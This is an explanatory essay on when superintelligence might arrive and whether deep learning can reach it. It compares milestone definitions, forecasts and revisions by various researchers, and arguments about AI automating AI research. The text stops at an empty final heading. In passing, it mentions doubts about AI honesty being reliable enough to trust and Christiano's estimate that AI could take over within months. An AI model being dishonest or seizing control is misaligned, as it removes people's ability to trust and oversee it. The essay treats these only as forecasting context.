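# When superintelligence might arrive, and whether deep learning can get there

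## What is being forecast, and what counts as current methods

Superintelligence means AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the 2040s and beyond, and some people think it will never be built. Most of these forecasts start from deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems, in which a very large network of simple numerical units learns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The disagreement about dates is therefore largely about whether deep learning can produce superintelligence, alone or with other techniques.

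### The milestones

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain people care about. He didn't specify which humans, or by how much. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a very demanding standard. It requires a superintelligence to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because, with unlimited technology, they could build a superintelligence and give it the problem.

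The same authors use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a much less capable system, one at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Other forecasters use it to mean AI that matches top experts at everything, so a date for AGI is nearly useless without a definition.

Professional and semi-professional forecasters have mostly moved to narrower milestones. The first four below come from the *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The last two come from surveys of AI researchers run by AI Impacts.

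| Milestone | What it takes |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | A leading AI company would give up its human software engineers to keep using it |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Superintelligence | Much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks |
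| High-level machine intelligence | Machines without human help do every task better and more cheaply than people |
| Full automation of labour | Machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people |

The milestones begin with coding and AI research because AI that does AI research might bring the later ones closer, and forecasters who believe this care most about when that process starts. The AI Futures Project also sets rough tests for the milestones. Its automated coder has to replace the company's human coders while using no more than 5% of the company's computing. Top-expert-dominating AI has to be able to automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given three months' preparation and a large technology company's resources. Superintelligence has to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. Nobody has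 a way to measure that distance, and the group describes its model of the step from research skill to general ability as very rough.

A system could pass that test for superintelligence and still fail Google DeepMind's, since beating the best individual is much easier than beating an entire research field. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Genewein and colleagues count millions of copies working together as one system, and software is easy to copy. They also grant that AI at expert level across the board would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. Some writers do call it superintelligence, so "superintelligence by 2030" can refer to either of two quite different systems.

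The choice of milestone can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and a 50% chance of full automation of labour by 2116.

These two forecasts are 69 years apart, but they ought to be close together. Occupations are made of tasks, and if machines do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see what is left of the occupation. Grace and colleagues did not know what caused the gap. Respondents to the second question had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and these concrete examples may have made automation seem harder. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the instructions were to "think feasibility, not adoption".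 *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, makes this mistake when it describes full automation of labour as a milestone that requires economic deployment, which the question expressly excluded.

Surveys can define the same term differently. In an earlier poll, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used "high-level machine intelligence" for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human. That is a far lower standard than the later survey's, yet the median respondent gave it a 50% chance of being met by around 2040 to 2050, almost the same date as in the later survey.

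Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definition.

### How current methods work

A neural network is a long calculation containing an enormous number of adjustable values, called weights. The weights start out random, so the output is noise. In *pretraining*, the network is given a large part of the text that humans have produced and repeatedly predicts what comes next. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the errors. Predicting text well takes more than grammar. The next line of a proof depends on the mathematics, and the next line of a program depends on what the program does, so a network that gets good at prediction also learns a good deal about mathematics and how programs work.

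The next stage is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and receives scores, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This is simplest for checkable tasks, whose results a computer can easily mark right or wrong, such as writing a formal proof or a program that comes with tests. The quality of open-ended tasks takes judgement or a long wait to assess, so the scores have to come from human raters or another model and are less reliable.

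The finished model can then produce better answers by using more computation when it runs. It can write out long chains of reasoning before answering, try several approaches and keep the best, or split a job among many copies of itself. It can also use tools to search the web, run code, and read and write files. A model that works through a long job in this way, choosing its own next steps, is called an *agent*.

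A model's weights normally stay fixed while it works. Information it picks up during a job stays in its context, which is the text it is currently processing, or in notes it saves to a file. Six months of work changes a human employee and makes them better at the job, but a model starts every session with the same weights, plus its notes. The developer can separately train it further and release a new version. In December 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the AI Futures Project, was mostly unimpressed by claims about what deep learning lacks, but he found two limitations plausible, one in learning continually from experience and the other in learning from as little data as humans need. He also thought developers might work around both with very large stores of notes, regular updates to the weights, and lessons pooled from all the copies at work.

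"Current methods" here means the combination of large pretrained networks, reinforcement learning, and the use of extra computation, tools and other agents at run time. Critics and defenders of deep learning sometimes have different combinations in mind. For example, the argument that predicting text can never amount to reasoning is about pretraining. Extending it to a system that has also practised on millions of problems and can run its own code would take further argument.

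### Three senses of "enough"

People who say that deep learning is enough, or is not, may be making any of three claims.

- Current methods are *sufficient by scale alone* if more computing and data will take them to superintelligence with no important new idea.
- They are *sufficient with extensions* if they get there after additions of the kind that researchers are already working on, such as lasting memory.
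- They are *sufficient to find a successor* if they can produce AI able to invent whatever further method is needed.

The claim about scale is the strongest, because if it holds, the other two presumably hold as well, since a superintelligence could surely do research on AI. Either of the other two could hold without the other. AI might be unable to do good research until humans have given it lasting memory, in which case extensions would suffice, but AI built with today's methods would not find the successor to those methods. Or every extension now under study might fail, and an AI doing research with all the present defects might still find something that no human was looking for.

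In much of the public argument, one side attacks scale alone while the other defends the successor claim. Kokotajlo, for example, defends the successor claim. In the December 2025 statement he thought it quite plausible that massively scaled-up versions of existing systems could automate all or almost all of AI research, and he expected new paradigms to arrive soon after that. He repeated the point in November 2026 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast conversation published by Patel (2026), saying that limitations such as the need for so much data would disappear once research sped up. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything a critic says about the defects of neural networks without changing their forecast by even a year. To change Kokotajlo's mind, the critic would have to show that those defects stop AI from doing AI research.

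The claim that deep learning needs new ideas is not itself a forecast, because it implies a long wait only if those ideas are hard for both humans and AI to find. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, could therefore consistently say at the 2026 AI summit in India that AGI needs one or two more breakthroughs and that it might come within five years.

The line between extending current methods and introducing a new idea is blurry. If somebody gives language models a memory that works as well as a human's, people will disagree about whether it is engineering or the breakthrough that some of them had said was needed.

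### How to read a forecast

A serious forecast spreads probability over many years, so a headline that names one year leaves out most of the forecast. In December 2025, for example, Eli Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, gave an automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. (Lifland has since moved to much earlier dates.) The gap between the 10% and 50% dates is five years, while the gap between the 50% and 90% dates is more than fifty. AI forecasts typically have this long right tail because the milestone cannot arrive before today, but progress can stall for decades for reasons nobody foresaw. Even Kokotajlo, who was more bullish than Lifland, gave a 6% chance at that time that AGI would still not exist in 2050.

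When a forecast has a long tail of later dates, the single most likely year usually falls before the median, the date by which the chance reaches 50%. When *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) published its detailed scenario of superhuman AI, 2027 was the group's most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Nine months later, several newspapers compared the original most likely year with newer median estimates and reported that the group had postponed its prediction. The group's medians had moved later, but this comparison made the change look larger than it was, as the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out.

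Forecasts also differ in how they treat the possibility that AGI never arrives. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports on a Forecasting Research Institute panel that was asked two questions: how likely it is that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and, if so, in which year. The experts' median answer to the second question was 2050. That date is conditional, so an ordinary forecast must also factor in the answer to the first question. Suppose an expert puts 80% on AGI before 2100 and, if it does come by then, 50% on its coming by 2050. The unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so the expert's unconditional median is later than 2050. Other methods give "never" no probability. Grace and colleagues, for example, fitted each respondent's answers with a curve that approaches 100% over time.

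Forecasts also depend on conditions, which are sometimes unstated. The 2047 date was conditional on science continuing without major disruption. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that its forecasters had not all made the same assumption. It now gives dates for development that goes as fast as is technically feasible. A law that delayed superintelligence by ten years would not prove such a forecast wrong, and anyone who expects such a law would need to add the delay separately.

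Three measures appear in nearly every argument about dates. *Effective compute* is the computation used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Four times the computation with algorithms three times as efficient is a twelvefold increase. A *time horizon* is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human. *Labour uplift* is how many times faster researchers or engineers work because of AI. It differs from how much faster AI itself improves, because experiments need computing power as well as people.

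### The present spread of views

In November 2026, many forecasters brought their dates forward in response to an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to a survey of the reactions by Mowshowitz (*Quickly, There’s No Time*, 2026). Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who spoke with Kokotajlo on Patel's podcast, moved much less and still doubts that AI can speed up its own development enough to set off an intelligence explosion, a loop in which better AI builds better AI ever faster.

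The dates in the table belong to different milestones and cannot simply be lined up against one another.

| Position | Example | Milestone and date |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027; 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028, if nobody substantially slows down |
| 2030s or 2040s | Erdil, in Patel | Full automation, median 2040; about 20% on an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
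| New ideas needed first | Hassabis | AGI, perhaps by about 2031, after one or two breakthroughs |
| Never, or a badly posed question | Various critics | No date |

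## The case for superintelligence before 2030

People who expect superintelligence within the next few years think that AI will soon take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then be much faster. Their argument has four steps.

1. AI already does most of the engineering at the leading laboratories.
2. Its research taste, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and drawing conclusions from them, is improving and will soon match that of the best human researchers.
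3. Once AI can replace those researchers, AI progress will speed up a great deal.
4. The resulting systems will master the remaining fields, and will invent any new method they need in order to do so.

### From engineering to research

The most detailed public evidence for the first two steps comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. By May, the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code going into its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. In its March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic also thought was somewhat too high.

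AI is also very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025, its best model sped up the code threefold on average. By April 2026, the average speed-up was 52-fold. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

Research taste is harder to measure. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions when the human researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the human had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This suggests that models are improving quickly, but not that the newer model has better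 taste than Anthropic's researchers, because the company deliberately picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly. By August, according to preliminary results that Halstead cites in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Claude Opus 5 had matched human experts' research taste on a set of tasks with checkable answers.

In another Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

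In all of these tests, somebody else set the goal. Anthropic says that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing which problems are worth working on, and that it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce that ability. But it argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. It also argues that AI would speed up research even if it never learned to choose problems well. If choosing directions used to take 5% of researchers' time and AI now did the rest, each researcher could direct up to twenty times as much work.

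The second reply supports a weaker conclusion than the argument needs. Researchers who direct twenty times as much work still set its direction, and step three is about what happens when a company no longer needs them. Halstead raises a different difficulty, that AI might have the technical skill to replace human engineers but judgement or honesty too unreliable for a company to let it.

### Why acceleration matters most

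The argument depends most on its third step. Someone can accept that AI will soon do excellent research and still expect superintelligence in the 2040s, if they think AI progress depends mainly on things that more researchers can't supply, such as computing power for experiments. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in late 2027, only two years remain before 2030, enough for a few new generations of models at the pace of recent years. For AI to become much better than the best humans at virtually everything in that time, progress would probably have to become several times faster and stay that way.

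Supporters say that the acceleration has begun. In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. METR's November estimate of Anthropic's pace also suggested a speedup. Both cover a period when humans still directed the research, so they are only indirect evidence of what will happen when humans no longer do. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson that puts superintelligence about a year away, but the model assumes that software improvements can sustain the acceleration without more hardware.

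The fourth step follows fairly naturally if the third is right. Building an AI that is good at law or biology is a problem in AI research, and so is giving AI a lasting memory or teaching it to learn from less data. The argument therefore requires only that current methods be good enough to find their successors, and the defects of neural networks matter only if they hold up AI research. An inability to learn on the job for months at a time might prevent an AI from running a company but matter much less for running thousands of short experiments.

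Delays are still possible, because some fields may need data that takes a long time to collect, and a process with many stages can get stuck at any of them. To allow for unforeseen obstacles, Halstead set a minimum of six months between an automated coder and top-expert-dominating AI in a quarter of his simulations. Without that minimum, some of them would presumably have made the transition faster.

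### Who expects it, and what exactly they forecast

The AI Futures Project has the most explicit forecast. If there is no substantial deliberate slowdown, it expects a superhuman AI researcher, probably in 2027, and gives a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. The group used several methods. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, while extending employees' own reports of labour uplift gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress, gives a median of February 2027. The group published quickly because it thought the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

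Neither milestone is superintelligence as defined here. A superhuman AI researcher could be bad at running a hospital, and top-expert-dominating AI only has to equal the best humans. News coverage tends to overlook this difference. For example, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported under a headline that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year.

Others have moved in the same direction but less far. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. If there is no slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Christiano's forecast can't be converted into a median date for any of the milestones because it only describes a possible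 event.

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, has provided evidence for the first step. In January 2026, when the best AI model had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks at a 50% success rate, she predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model reached about twelve hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The twelve-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, and her forecast covered only software tasks, so it doesn't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

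Leaders of AI companies give similar dates for vaguer milestones. By April 2025 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027*. Anthropic also predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, Amodei's term for AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work on its own for long periods. This is roughly comparable to top-expert-dominating AI. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made the prediction precise enough to check and concluded that it probably wouldn't come true.

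In June, Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if scaling laws, the observed relationship between computing power and capability, held for another year or two. That implies a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028, somewhat later than Anthropic's earlier prediction.

OpenAI's plans are more modest than the AI Futures Project's forecast. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a considerable part of the company's research alongside its human researchers (新智元, *奥特曼押注2028*, 2026). A superhuman AI researcher would make those people unnecessary, and the AI Futures Project expects one sooner. In September Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an earlier goal, an "AI research intern" (Constantin, *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, 2026). His latest statements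 are bolder and less precise. In early December he said that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Deccan Chronicle, *AI Progress 'Astonishing', Driving 'New Renaissance'*, 2026). Days later he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) points out in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that this phrase has no agreed threshold or set date.

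These company leaders have a financial interest in being believed. OpenAI released its June plan on the day it confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. But Altman and Amodei both now want limits on how fast AI may improve itself, which suggests that their talk of acceleration is more than a sales pitch. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, also found that company leaders had been only slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

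### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates moved

Both men's dates moved later between April 2025 and January 2026, and have moved earlier since then. The table gives their medians for the two milestones with the longest record.

| Milestone | Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
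| Top-expert-dominating AI | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | late 2029 | 2032 |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast later mainly because events were running behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) later put measurable progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, then revised that to 75%. Lifland's reasons had more to do with modelling. He moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, after the group corrected its original model and after evidence that AI tools had been slowing programmers down, and to 2035 in November because of early results from the new AI Futures Model. The model's website showed dates based on Lifland's assumptions by default, and according to the AI Futures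 Project, several newspapers presented them as Kokotajlo's.

The reversal came in April 2026, when Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had kept up a fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also decided that an automated coder would need a time horizon of one year instead of three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That was a personal judgement, and it shows how much these dates depend on assumptions that nobody can measure.

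The August change was smaller. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two methods, one based on labour uplift in coding and the other on AI companies' revenue, and these gave similar dates to the old method based on time horizons. Kokotajlo took the agreement as a reason for more confidence, but it is a fairly weak one, because the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and admitted that they might have unconsciously favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views.

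The November change was much larger, and METR's report was the main cause. The forecasters calculated from the report that progress was already 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. His median for a superhuman AI researcher had been around the end of 2028, but within three months he and all his colleagues thought 2027 more likely than not.

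### The objection that the date keeps moving

A forecast can move by years in a matter of months and still be useful. The forecasters anticipated the objection that such changes make a forecast worthless, and subtitled their April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If they knew that next year's evidence would push their date later, they should move it later today. Good forecasts therefore change in directions that nobody could have predicted, and a forecast that never changed would not reflect new evidence.

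The predicted date has also been getting nearer, whereas the usual complaint about AI predictions is that it recedes as time passes. In November 2020 Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that the point of no return would come by 2030, then ten years away. In January 2026, after his dates had moved later for a year, his median for top-expert-dominating AI was the end of 2030, five years away. Lifland's earlier record is more troubling than the recent reversals. His median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and finally 2031 in April 2025. Five moves in a row in the same direction suggest that he was underreacting each time. He has said that in 2021 he deliberately discounted early dates because he thought people who work on AI were biased towards them.

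The authors' reply addresses the direction of the moves better than their size. An event that the most aggressive forecaster gave less than a 4% chance happened within three months, so either they were unlucky or their model was wrong. They think the model was wrong but haven't yet worked out why. Mowshowitz's complaint is nearly the opposite of the usual one. He says forecasters should have moved months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the acceleration that METR later confirmed.

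We should know fairly soon whether the November forecast is right, unless the companies slow down first. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has already delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is too short to excuse a miss of a year or more, but a much longer pause would break the condition the forecast depends on.

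## The case for arrival in the 2030s or 2040s

Many people think deep learning will reach superintelligence but will take another ten or twenty years, because AI needs things that research alone can't supply, such as data on how people do their jobs and far more computing power.

Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, has made this case in the most detail. His median for full automation is 2040. In a debate that Patel published in November, Erdil said he thinks an early intelligence explosion is much less likely than Kokotajlo does. He traced the difference to the *software-only singularity*, the idea that AI could keep improving AI many times over with fixed computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data. Ten years of progress might then take six months. Erdil thinks this has a 10–20% chance of happening in the next three years.

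### Automating the economy first

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) expects AI to spread gradually through the economy until growth becomes explosive. AI's earnings would pay for more chips, and its use at work would produce data to train better systems. Growth would accelerate only after AI had automated much of the economy, so the acceleration couldn't make that automation happen sooner. People who expect superintelligence before 2030 think instead that companies will automate AI research first and that everything else will follow.

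One of his reasons is that AI research is harder than it looks. Researchers deal with a lot of messy detail besides writing code and thinking about results, so he doesn't expect AI to take over their job much sooner than remote work in general. Recent figures from the AI companies give this some support. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would take less than two years at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo assumed in April. That delay is too short to move a forecast from 2027 to 2040. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations had predicted, and if that continues,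 the delay will be far longer.

Erdil also argues that experiments require computing power and data as well as ideas. Many important software improvements seem to work only at large scale, so a company that added a million researchers but no chips might not discover them. He admits that his arguments are "not very strong" and that, if they fail, a software-only singularity is about as likely as not.

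### Expertise outside AI research

Even if Erdil is wrong about AI research and some company has a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, that company won't necessarily have an AI that can match the best lawyers, diplomats or hospital managers. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, made this point against forecasters who had moved their dates after METR's report on Anthropic. The report covered how far AI is automating AI research, but contained no evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to top-expert-dominating AI. In the AI Futures Model, that step is just another research milestone. People who forecast later dates usually dispute that step.

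Tadepalli had earlier published an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. He now also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but his point about expertise would hold even if it did. He finds it plausible that open-ended tasks will hold AI back, and says he hasn't thought about it enough to be sure. His argument therefore exposes a gap in the case for 2027, but it isn't enough to conclude that the step will take a decade.

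The main argument offered for arrival in the 2030s or 2040s is that AI lacks training data for most jobs. Language models learned to write because people had already put an enormous amount of text online, and most work leaves no comparable record. A hospital manager leaves behind emails, but usually little record of her conversations, the options she rejected, or which decisions worked. AI can practise programming millions of times because the results can be checked automatically. Nobody can simulate a hospital well enough to find out whether a reorganisation would succeed, so the data has to come from real hospitals, and it can be gathered only as fast as they operate.

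This would matter less if skill at one job carried over easily to others, but Erdil also doubts that it does. Epoch AI's podcast *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, which he recorded with Matthew Barnett, covers both the shortage of data for agents and the persistent difficulty of transferring skills between tasks.

### The slowest task sets the pace

Most work consists of tasks that depend on one another, so AI that does some of them extremely fast may not speed up the whole project much. If AI does nine-tenths of a project instantly and the rest takes as long as before, the project goes ten times faster. If half of it still takes as long as before, the project goes only twice as fast, even with a smarter AI.

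*AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), by the programmer George Hotz (geohot), describes delays at his company, comma, which makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, components fail after 20 minutes, the boat from China takes three weeks, and a chip takes three months to make. He says these delays generally have little to do with how fast humans work.

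Delays like these clearly limit what AI can accomplish, but they may not limit how capable it can become. An AI could be a better chip designer than any human even if every chip still took three months to make. Similarly, Narayanan (2026) claims in *What will be left for us to work on?* that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, which could be true even in a world that already had superintelligence. Slow physical processes delay superintelligence itself only if AI needs what they produce, either as hardware or as data to learn from, and Erdil thinks it needs both.

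### Perception and physical skill

Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but couldn't pick out the cats in a photograph as well as people can until the 2010s. The paradox is named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to give computers an adult's skill at checkers and very hard to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility (quoted in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*). The usual explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, and hardly any time to refine algebra.

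The definition of superintelligence used here covers only cognitive tasks, so an AI can meet it without being able to fold a shirt. But Erdil applies the paradox to office work too. In 2025 he estimated that computers were billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research agent did. If this pattern continues, AI will have little or no advantage in speed or cost when it first becomes able to do the remaining jobs. Companies will then need a huge number of chips to replace the people who do them.

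Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who wrote the fact-check, rejects the paradox. According to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, he thinks it reflects AI technologists' values more than the facts. He could well be right that it isn't a general law, since people notice the surprising cases and forget the many tasks that are easy or hard for both humans and machines. Erdil's comparison of speeds doesn't depend on a general law, but it has only three data points, the most recent from early 2025, and models have changed a great deal since then.

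### From revenue to a date

None of these reasons yields a number of years, so Erdil estimated one from revenue. American workers receive about 60% of national income, and jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of wages. Scaling this up to the whole world, with an allowance for poorer countries, he estimated that employers pay about $20 trillion a year for work that can be done remotely. Using the chip maker Nvidia's revenue as a guide, he estimated that the AI industry would earn that much in seven or eight years if Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially.

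Erdil expected growth to slow, as internet companies' revenue growth did after 2000. In his preferred forecast, the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling, so each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes seven or eight doublings, and the seventh takes more than eight times as long as the first. This slowdown lengthens the forecast from eight years to about twenty. He gave remote work only a 30% chance of being fully automated within ten years.

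The calculation assumes that AI will cost about as much as the workers it replaces. If AI did the same work for a tenth of the price, the industry would need to earn only $2 trillion, and the forecast would no longer need its last three doublings, which are the slowest. Erdil's date therefore depends on his views about speed and cost.

Erdil's forecasts have also moved earlier. In 2023 his median for automating 99% of fully remote jobs was 40 years away. By April 2025 he expected full automation of remote work in about 20 years, and his median is now 2040, 14 years away. A reviewer who later commented on *AI Timelines*, the 2023 debate between Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra, judged that progress had been substantially faster than in Erdil's median scenario. The reviewer also thought Kokotajlo had predicted somewhat too much progress for 2024. Erdil's probability of a software-only singularity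 has risen too. In 2025 he gave a similar event about a 10% chance over a decade, and he now gives 10–20% over three years.

### How far apart Erdil and Kokotajlo are

Erdil's 2040 and Kokotajlo's 2027 are dates for different things, so the 13-year gap doesn't measure how much the two men disagree. Patel writes that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, but Kokotajlo made a narrower claim in the debate, that companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research that year. Erdil's date is for full automation. Patel's summary doesn't define that term, but if it includes physical work, companies would have to build an enormous number of robots first. Even a shared definition wouldn't make the dates precise, since Sarma and colleagues report that the framing of a question can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years.

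Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference, and that either probability was high enough for the world to need a plan.

A difference of that size can still move a median a long way. Suppose an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by the early 2030s. Erdil's 20% chance of such an explosion then accounts for 20 of the 50 percentage points he gives to full automation by 2040. The other 30 must come from the 80% of cases without an early explosion, so the chance of full automation by 2040 in those cases is just under 40%, and the median is later than 2040. If he raised his 20% to 55% and kept his other opinions, his overall median would move to the early 2030s. Most of the distance between the two forecasts therefore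 comes from different milestones and from one real disagreement, over how far AI can improve itself without more computing and data.

### Could an automated researcher solve the data problem?

AI researchers already work on getting better data and learning more from it, so an automated researcher could too. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to equal the best human experts in every field by 2030, soon after it equals the best AI researchers. He answered critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), partly by arguing that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for text and images of all kinds. Patel thinks GPT-6 is still a narrow system that can solve famous mathematical problems but can't edit his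 videos. Yet it is far better than GPT-3 at practically everything, and he thinks automated research could make that much progress in a single year.

He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, also compared the datasets and network designs that researchers used for pretraining between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering it and at generating synthetic data. This work required no expertise outside machine learning, so an automated researcher could presumably do it too.

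But pretraining starts with text that already exists. To extend the result to managing a hospital, Patel has to assume that existing data already contains what a good manager knows, or that AI can generate it. Generating data works well for mathematics because a computer can check the proofs. It is much harder to see how an AI would check examples of good management that it invented.

Kokotajlo replies that automated researchers would build AI that needs less data, and that human experts show this is possible. A surgeon becomes excellent after perhaps fifteen years of training, on far less data than a language model reads. An AI that learned as efficiently, and pooled the lessons of thousands of copies working at once, might need months in each profession instead of decades. This is a good answer to Erdil if automated researchers can find such a learning method using roughly the computing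 power they already have. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about the same question in their dispute over the software-only singularity. Whether someone expects the data shortage to last will therefore depend on whether they believe in that singularity, so the shortage gives little independent reason to expect a long delay.

### Erdil's predictions for 2027

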